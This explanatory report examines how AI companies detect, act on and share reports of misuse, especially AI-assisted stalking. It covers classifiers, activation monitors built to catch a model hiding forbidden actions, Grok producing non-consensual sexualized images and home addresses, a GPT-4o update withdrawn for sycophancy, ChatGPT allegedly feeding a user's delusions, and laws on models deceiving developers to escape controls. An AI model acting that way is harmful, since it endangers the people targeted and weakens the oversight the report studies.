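These reports include only misuse that somebody caught, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Readers therefore can't tell from them what share of misuse the companies detect. A longer list next year need not mean more misuse, just as more reports of AirTag stalking need not mean more stalking.

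### How often the checks are wrong

The best published error rates cover only the first check. In January 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It generated 10,000 prompts meant to get round the model's safeguards, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of ordinary traffic.

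In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needed less computing power and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It judged each reply in the context of the conversation, because the earlier version could miss harm that was only visible in that context. A lightweight check screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a check that used more computing power. At that refusal rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would still refuse about 50,000, and, as with tracking alerts, most of these would probably be false alarms.

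We can learn little about stalking from these figures, because questions about making a nerve agent contain technical details that a classifier can learn to recognize, while questions about a woman's new address often don't. The tests also used prompts that Anthropic had written, and real attackers adapt, so the company also pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic met its goal of building an internal method that finds as many serious weaknesses as all of those outsiders together. The company compared the method with bounty programmes that ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. The comparison doesn't measure how many attackers get through.

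No company appears to have published comparable rates for account checks, the grouping of accounts or human review. A company could measure them by hiring testers to harmlessly imitate stalking projects, some within one account and some across several, and counting how many its staff caught. It would also need reviewers to check a random sample of accounts that no system had flagged, because checking only flagged accounts would reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

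### Monitoring the model's internal activity

Some newer monitors look at what happens inside the model. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates with them before it produces an answer. The probes mentioned earlier look for particular patterns in these numbers. Another method translates the numbers into sentences.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the same information. But training doesn't reward the description for being true. The researchers found that the descriptions became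 more informative during training, and they checked several of them with independent methods.

According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic wants tools that translate a model's internal activity because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

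The main purpose of this work is to catch bad behaviour by the model itself, such as hiding a forbidden action. It may help less against misuse by people, whose requests the company can already read. It could still help if a model infers something the user never says, such as that the "friend" he wants to surprise is hiding from him. The same ability also raises a privacy concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context.

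### What monitoring costs in privacy

Monitoring for stalking can expose the people it is meant to protect. A woman planning to leave a violent partner might tell a chatbot where she will go, what car he drives and which evenings he works. A monitoring system may flag her because she seems to be watching him. A stranger may then read her plans, and the company may keep them for longer than it otherwise would.

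In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that studies how people use Claude without analysts reading their conversations. It works in stages:

1. Claude reduces each conversation to a short description of its topic and other features, leaving out personal details.
2. The system groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group. The system removes groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information.
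4. Analysts browse the groups.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to influence search results. The pattern across their conversations broke the rules, although no individual conversation did. Clio also revealed false alarms. For example, a classifier had flagged people for sharing personal information when they were only asking for help with their own CVs.

Anthropic removed the spam network, so some of its staff must have been able to trace the group to individual accounts. Using Clio for enforcement therefore gives users less privacy than using it for statistics. Anthropic has also continued to use Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work and elsewhere.

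Google researchers proposed a stricter version, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data can have only a small, known effect on the results. In the standard definition, adding or removing that data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. A smaller ε protects privacy better but makes the results less accurate.

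Neither Clio nor differentially private analysis would be much good at finding a particular man who is trying to locate a woman. Clio removes groups with too few users, and differential privacy is designed to hide any individual's contribution. A company can use these methods to learn that a kind of misuse exists and to help design a classifier for it, but someone then has to examine identifiable accounts to find the man.

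### Missing records and customers the developer cannot see

Companies also delete data to protect privacy, which limits how far back an investigator can look. Under the consumer rules it introduced in 2025, Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if users let it train on them. Otherwise, it deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting them. It could keep flagged conversations for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. OpenAI normally kept monitoring logs from business software for up to 30 days.

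If a stalker used such software to ask one relevant question a month, the logs of the first two questions would be gone by the fourth, unless a classifier had flagged them. Keeping all logs longer would help investigators, but it would also keep a record of the plans of people like the woman who is leaving her partner. Keeping only the flagged logs is a reasonable compromise for obvious misuse, but it fails when each request looks harmless by itself.

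Some business customers have agreements that the developer will not store their requests after answering them. Others reach a model through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, has told users of its Bedrock service that the developers of the models on it cannot see their prompts. A developer may still run classifiers when a request is made, but its investigators have little or nothing to read afterwards.

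When one company builds a model and another makes it available to users, much of the monitoring falls to the second company, the deployer. The company behind a dating app's chatbot can tell which user sent each message, while the model's developer may see only a stream of requests from the app. The deployer is better placed to notice that one user keeps asking about the same woman, but a small company may have no investigators. Attackers can also exploit weak security at a developer's customers. Anthropic says that every key stolen in the ShinyHunters thefts came from a customer's systems, not from Anthropic's.

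### Is there evidence of AI-assisted stalking?

There is strong evidence that states and political groups use AI to profile and locate people. In the Chinese operations that Anthropic disrupted, one person used Claude to find Uyghur businesses in Syria and identify people there who might agree to become informants. Another asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The French-speaking hacktivist built a search engine for exposing supporters of a political movement by name, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers. Anthropic says one person built the whole platform.

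That last case is the closest to private stalking because one person did work that would once have needed a team, but the motive was political. The report's seven areas of harm include surveillance, but its surveillance cases concern states, their contractors and spyware companies. It has no cases involving former partners, perhaps because they rarely use AI for surveillance, because their requests are hard to recognize, or because Anthropic was looking for more novel cases.

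Journalists have tested chatbots more directly. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them and an outdated one for seven more. Futurism reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused similar requests. It later reported that Grok also gave detailed advice on following someone.

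Ten out of 33 is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 49%. The journalists did not choose the names at random, and xAI may have changed Grok since. The companies' safeguards differed in the test, so someone refused by one chatbot could try another. The test doesn't show how much Grok added, since many of these addresses were probably available from websites that sell personal information.

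AI can also do things those websites cannot. In early 2026 Lermen, Paleka and colleagues showed that language models could match anonymous online accounts to named people. In their best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The researchers tested the system on people whose identities they already knew, and many real targets would leave fewer clues. Still, someone who has fled an abuser and posts under a false name has good reason to worry.

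Court records provide the clearest evidence of harm to an individual. In 2025, US prosecutors said a Massachusetts man gave chatbots a professor's personal details, including her home address, and had them impersonate her in sexual conversations with strangers and invite them to her house. He agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking. The case shows that such abuse happens, but not how common it is.

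Evidence of misuse is much scarcer for AI models than for trackers. No AI source is comparable to Motherboard's 150 police reports or the 40,000 complaints that Apple allegedly received, and official surveys have no question about whether a stalker used a chatbot. Victims often couldn't answer such a question, because a chatbot that helped a stalker work out an address leaves nothing for the victim to find, unlike an AirTag under a car.

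## What do AI companies do once misuse is found or reported?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can act on misuse within minutes. It can refuse a request, close an account or switch off a feature without recalling a device or waiting for customers to install anything. But a woman whose former partner has been using a chatbot against her would not learn of it from any of these steps, and the company faces a much harder decision about when to tell her or the police.

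### From refusing a request to warning a target

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for handling dangers that appear only after a company has released a model. It treats these dangers as incidents. The company prepares for them, monitors its model, acts, and then recovers and follows up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the actions this plan involves. A company can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its features or permitted uses, or shut it down. It can combine these measures, and it needs to set thresholds for using them.

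O'Brien and colleagues focused on catastrophic risks, where the priority is to stop the model from doing more damage. When one user is stalking one person, the police or the person at risk may also need to know, so the table adds both.

| Response | Whom it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | One user, once | The user can reword it or try another chatbot |
| Warn or ban an account | One user | The user can ignore the warning or open another account |
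| Change a filter | Everyone who makes similar requests | It will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones |
| Restrict a feature | Everyone who uses it | The same feature may remain available elsewhere in the product |
| Withdraw a model | All its users | Downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep working |
| Tell the police | The user and anyone at risk | The report may be a false alarm, or the police may not act |
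| Tell the person at risk | That person and the user | The company may not know who or where the person is |

AI companies now routinely refuse requests, ban accounts and adjust filters. OpenAI also lets banned users appeal and refers some accounts to the police. Companies withdraw models less often. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Nobody had misused the update, but its withdrawal showed how quickly a company can replace a model that hundreds of millions of people use. No large AI company appears to have promised to warn people when its users threaten them.

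### How xAI restricted Grok

People misused xAI's Grok in public view. Grok answers users publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, so when someone asked it to undress a woman in a photo, anyone could see the result. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January 2026 that Grok had been creating sexualized images of people, including minors, in the previous few days. Grok's usage policy prohibited sexualizing children. The French government accused Grok the same day of generating "clearly illegal" content.

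The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. That is 200,000 a day, or more than 8,000 an hour. It fits with the thousands of requests an hour that industry watchdogs described in Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Moderators could not realistically have removed images one by one at that rate, so xAI had to change the feature itself. It did so in stages:

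1. In the week of 5 January, it limited image generation and editing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Only paying subscribers could now use these functions through the Grok account on X, and xAI said this would help it hold abusers accountable.
2. On 14 January, it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to paying subscribers too.
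3. In the same statement, which DW, the German broadcaster, quotes, it said it would also stop all users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Limiting access to subscribers was a weak start, because subscribers could still make the same images. The later measures were better targeted but didn't cover the whole product. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reports that the Associated Press checked on 15 January and found that free users could still use the editing tool through a button on X and on Grok's website and app. Someone with a free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis.

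The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a larger test by Reuters. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, said the people in them had not consented, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds. Even if xAI had changed nothing, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

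In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok they would use the picture to degrade the person. Real abusers usually hide their purpose, so these requests should have been easy to refuse. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, which suggests that xAI could have built a better filter.

The reporters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing large numbers of sexualized images. xAI had mostly fixed the part of the problem that everyone could see, so a fall in public complaints would have made the restrictions look more effective than they were. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced the changes.

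### What regulators could reach

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, but only into X. Three weeks later it said the Online Safety Act limited its power over images people make with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could examine whether X had reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on its network, but it could not investigate xAI for making the tool. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, reports that Ofcom also planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March.

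By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The images had spread in days, but nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

European Union law had a similar gap. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). The Act covers online platforms and search engines, as Tech Policy Press's *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains, so it applies to Grok as part of X but not to a separate app that undresses people in photos.

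The EU then banned nudification tools by amending its AI Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), 11 months after the French complaint.

The EU ban on nudification apps covers both systems made for this purpose and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The safety requirement matters more for Grok because it is a general-purpose chatbot. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide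 turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its wording, which applies to realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of someone "engaged in sexually explicit activities" without explicit consent. A picture of a colleague in a bikini probably shows neither. The rule xAI announced in January is stricter in that respect, but a regulator can't fine xAI for breaking its own rule. It is also too early to know how authorities will enforce the ban.

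### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In June 2025, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before taking her own life, according to DW. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

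O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes OpenAI's description of the misuse as "furtherance of violent activities". Without the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers applied their standard correctly.

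OpenAI's staff may have disagreed about what to do. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, some wanted to alert the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm, is suing OpenAI in another case, so it has an interest in making the company look bad, but it attributes these details to the newspaper. It also quotes OpenAI's threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

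The word "imminent" is hard to apply to an attack that is eight months away. In June 2025 Van Rootselaar may not have had a plan, and a reviewer could honestly have found that she did not meet the threshold. But after banning her, OpenAI could no longer watch that account for signs that she was becoming more dangerous. The ban also did not keep her off ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, although the company had a system for spotting banned users who return.

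According to the letter, OpenAI had started to revise its referral criteria "several months" earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. O'Leary said the company would have referred the account it banned in June under the revised protocol. She also promised direct points of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

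If those looser criteria were in place before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary does not mention such a review, which would have covered far fewer accounts than routine monitoring does and might have led to a referral before 10 February. It's impossible to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police would still have needed grounds to act.

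Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### A stalking victim's report to OpenAI

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI, saying it had ignored her warning about a former boyfriend. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) sets out her case, which no court has yet tested. She hasn't seen his conversations with ChatGPT and relies on what he sent her, including emails to OpenAI that he copied her on.

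Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After she left him, he had it write dozens of false psychological reports about her. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. She says he sent one of the reports to her family, friends, business associates and managers. The main events in her account are:

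- **28 August 2025:** OpenAI closes his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appeals, and the company upholds its decision the same day.
- **29 August:** OpenAI restores the account and apologizes for closing it incorrectly.
- **By 31 August:** He emails OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that names Doe. The reply gives him advice on logging in.
- **13 November:** Doe writes to OpenAI, gives his name and email address, calls him her stalker and asks for a permanent ban.
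- **14 November:** A reply from the support address calls her report "extremely serious and troubling". She hears nothing more.
- **31 December to 6 January 2026:** He threatens her with injury, uses ChatGPT to encode a threatening message and asks her who is going to kill her.
- **January:** Police arrest him, and he faces four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

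The complaint criticizes the employee who restored the account in August for overlooking conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But Doe's evidence for that title is a screenshot the user sent her on about 25 September, almost four weeks later, so the conversation may not have existed in August. The employee may also have been right that the user was not working on a weapon, but a reviewer who checks only whether the original flag was correct can miss another danger in the same account.

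Her criticism of what happened in November is stronger. By then OpenAI had his name and email address, a description of the abuse, an account it had already closed once and, if the screenshot is genuine, a conversation about expanding a list connected with violence. A reviewer who opened the account could have checked much of what she said.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes part of OpenAI's response, in which the company says it has continued to improve how ChatGPT responds "in sensitive moments" with help from mental health clinicians. These improvements may help users in a crisis, but OpenAI doesn't say in the quoted part what it did with Doe's report.

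On 8 April a criminal court ordered the man's release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). It's unclear what the court decided in May, and there seems to be no public ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

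### When should a company tell the police?

Even after Tumbler Ridge, there are reasons for a company not to report everyone who writes about violence. People write about it when they are angry, afraid, working on a novel or trying to understand something that happened to them. A police visit can frighten or endanger an innocent person, especially one in a mental health crisis. If users expect ChatGPT to report them, some may also stop talking about violent thoughts, and the company would lose the chance to direct them to help.

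An example with invented numbers shows the effect of loosening a company's criteria for reporting users to the police. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning serious attacks. Automated checks flag 40 of the 50, along with 1 in 100,000 of everyone else, which adds 5,000 people. Human reviewers then refer 36 of the 40 attackers and 5% of the 5,000 others to the police, who receive 286 reports, about one in eight of them about an actual attacker. If reviewers used looser criteria and referred 39 of the attackers and 10% of the others, the police would learn of three more attackers and receive reports on 250 more innocent people, or about 83 for each additional attacker.

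Many people would accept that trade if the police began by checking their records and talking to the person, but far fewer would if armed officers broke down the door. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends on how the police will respond, so companies have good reason to agree on that response with them beforehand. In its report, a company could also state how sure it is and what it has not been able to check. At present, companies mostly make these judgements themselves.

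The law offers limited guidance. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Its reasoning depended on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. A chatbot company has no comparable training or professional role, and usually knows much less about the person. But it has a written record of what the user said, and some people now confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist.

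In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known in Doe's case, because she says she told the company herself.

### When should it tell the person at risk?

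Warning the target can help even if the police do nothing. She might stay with a friend, seek a protective order or tell her employer not to give out her address. But a company that sees only a first name in a conversation may be unable to find her, and could warn the wrong woman. A stalker could also fake a warning to frighten her. Even a genuine warning might do harm if she shares a home or a phone with the user.

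Privacy law may also make it easier for a company to alert the police than to warn the target. The US Stored Communications Act lets certain online services give the contents of communications to a government body in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but it has no matching exception for giving them to a private person. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to chatbots, and a warning without details may not reveal any contents. Still, a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to call the police first.

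Most of these problems are smaller when the target has already contacted the company. The company then knows who she is and how she wants to be reached, and can compare her report with the account she reported. It still has to consider that a report may be false, since an abusive man could claim that his former partner is stalking him to get her account closed or learn what she has told a chatbot. The company should not show either person the other's conversations, but it could check the account, preserve the records for the police, and tell the person who reported it whether it has finished its review.

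Doe's side wants more from OpenAI, arguing in a complaint quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Stalker's Best Friend* that the company could "shed light on" the man's location and plans if it cooperated. Giving those details to the police would be easier to justify than giving them to Doe, because officers can verify a threat and a court can oversee what they do. Telling Doe only that the man had named her as a target would reveal much less and might be enough for her to protect herself.

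### Reporting misuse without being a customer

Someone who knows which chatbot an abuser used may still have no account with the company and no link to a harmful conversation. Doe knew her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT because he told her, but she still had to use general email addresses to report him. A company could improve on this by offering a form for people without accounts, giving each report a case number, and having staff who can search for the user named in the report.

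The law gives more help with images that appear on a platform. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms such as X to accept reports of illegal content from affected people who don't use the service, including the person shown in an image. Ofcom's remaining investigation of X covers the platform's systems for reports and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

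In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, whether real or made with AI, after a valid request from the person shown in it. That person doesn't need an account, but must send a signed request that identifies the image, states that they did not consent to its publication and gives contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply. The removal duty began on 19 May 2026, four months after the worst of the Grok images.

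The removal duty would have helped some of those women, but not quickly. At 200,000 images a day, Grok would have produced another 400,000 in the two days allowed for removing one. It also covers only images that show nudity or sexual acts, so it would not have applied to most bikini pictures. The duty applies to services that mainly host what their users post, which includes X but probably not a chatbot that sends a picture or a false psychological report to one user. Doe could not have used it against her ex-boyfriend's emails.

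False requests are a problem here too. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith and penalizes those that fail to remove unlawful ones, so a platform has good reason to delete an image before checking the request. Digital rights groups have warned that people could exploit this to suppress posts they dislike. That risk seems worth taking for a sexual image, since removing one usually does the public little harm, but acting before checking would be a bad way to handle requests to close someone's chatbot account or send the police to their home.

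Victims can also sue, but a lawsuit may expose them to more abuse. A group of women is suing xAI over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. In July 2026, a federal judge in California let them keep their names secret. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge found their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable.

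## How do AI companies share reports of misuse with each other and with governments?

When an AI company bans a user for stalking, no general law requires it to tell other AI companies, and the user can open an account with another chatbot the same day. AI companies share some information about misuse with each other, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have set rules on what companies must report to officials. But most of these arrangements cover weapons, cyberattacks and other large-scale dangers, and few would apply to a man using a chatbot to find one woman.

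### What a company could pass on

Account and network details are the most useful information for catching a particular person. If a company bans a man for trying to find his former partner, it could give other companies his email address, payment details or network address so they can check whether he has an account with them too. These details are also the most sensitive, because they identify him and he may be innocent. They also go out of date quickly, since anyone can get a new email address.

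A description of the stalker's method stays useful for longer and need not identify anybody. The company might report that people get round refusals by posing as couriers with an undelivered parcel. Other companies could then test the same story on their own models and adjust their filters. This would make the method harder for future stalkers to use, but it wouldn't help those companies identify this stalker among their users.

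Companies can compare their safeguards by sharing test results. A company that has measured how often its model gives out private addresses could share its questions as well as the score, so that others can run the same test. Companies can also share specific vulnerabilities, such as prompts that make a model ignore its rules. The same prompt often works on several companies' models, so it is important to share it quickly, but a leak would give attackers a working method.

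### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main information-sharing arrangement between AI companies. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose chatbot Grok gave out home addresses in Futurism's test, is not a member.

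Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of possible attackers.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

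A stalker who asks ordinary questions through an ordinary account doesn't clearly fit any of these. If he used a jailbreak, members could share it, and perhaps his details too, because he had manipulated a model. But members would have no obvious reason under the agreement to share anything if he only asked for help sorting a woman's social media posts by date.

The Frontier Model Forum chose this narrow scope deliberately. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that well-defined categories bring together teams working on the same problems and spare them a flood of irrelevant reports. It also lists nine permitted uses of the information, all related to safety or security. One of them includes profiling "threat actors", so the agreement allows for information about people, but it leaves out most stalkers because of the kind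 of harm it covers.

The public knows little about what Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Members have also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. This work may be the most relevant to stalking, because a question about where someone now works can also have a legitimate or harmful purpose.

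The Forum has not published the agreement, the number of reports, which companies sent them or how quickly the others acted. It says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no example that an outsider could check. It has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret while they still work, but a count of reports, and of how many led to a fix, would be much less useful to an attacker.

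Companies also exchange tips about particular users. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about the person behind the fake Kenyan posts. Neither company seems to have said whether that tip went through the Forum.

### Sharing information to stop copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

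Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If someone then releases the distilled model openly, people can misuse it without any company watching. This risk applies to stalking as well as to cyberattacks. But distillation also helps competitors catch up, so the companies have a commercial reason to cooperate on stopping it. They lack that reason when the victim is a stalker's former partner.

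Detecting distillation can depend on linking accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than one busy customer might have. Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The companies sharing this information have not published a full list of what they exchange. If they exchange account details, they have already found a legal way to share the kind of information that could expose a stalker who uses several chatbots.

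### What child-safety schemes exchange

Online platforms have shared information about child sexual abuse for much longer. In 2009, Microsoft helped develop PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a hash that stays almost the same if someone resizes the image. Platforms compare new uploads with lists of hashes from known abuse images, so they can find copies without sending the images to one another. This works because the image is illegal wherever it appears. The method is harder to apply to a stalker's questions, because they have no fixed wording and may be harmless when someone else asks them.

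Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition announced in November 2023, is a closer model for sharing reports of stalking. Its members exchange signals such as email addresses, usernames and coded words that abusers use. The first participants included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap. A signal does not prove that someone broke the rules, so each company must investigate before it acts. During the pilot, Meta investigated web addresses supplied by the file-storage company Mega and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

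Child-safety teams also have one place to send reports. When online services become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. More users and more image uploads probably explain part of the rise. There is no comparable centre for reports of AI-assisted stalking.

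### What companies must report to governments

The laws on AI incidents require a formal report after a specified event. They differ in who has to report and how quickly.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
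| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Has applied since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | National market surveillance authority | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

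SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its reporting duty covers all of them, according to ZwillGen, whose reading matches the wording of the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) instead attributes the duty to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

According to Counsel Stack, a Californian report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the reports are exempt from public records requests, although officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well the system works.

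New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Act adopts some of California's key definitions but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. IRMI adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so a victim could not sue a company under it for failing to report.

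The EU postponed its high-risk rules in the same 2026 amendment that banned nudification apps, but the reporting duty for general-purpose models did not depend on those rules. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for these reports, including 10 days after a company learns that its model was involved in a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

### Would any of them cover stalking?

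California's law would not cover a typical stalking case, even if it ended in murder. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

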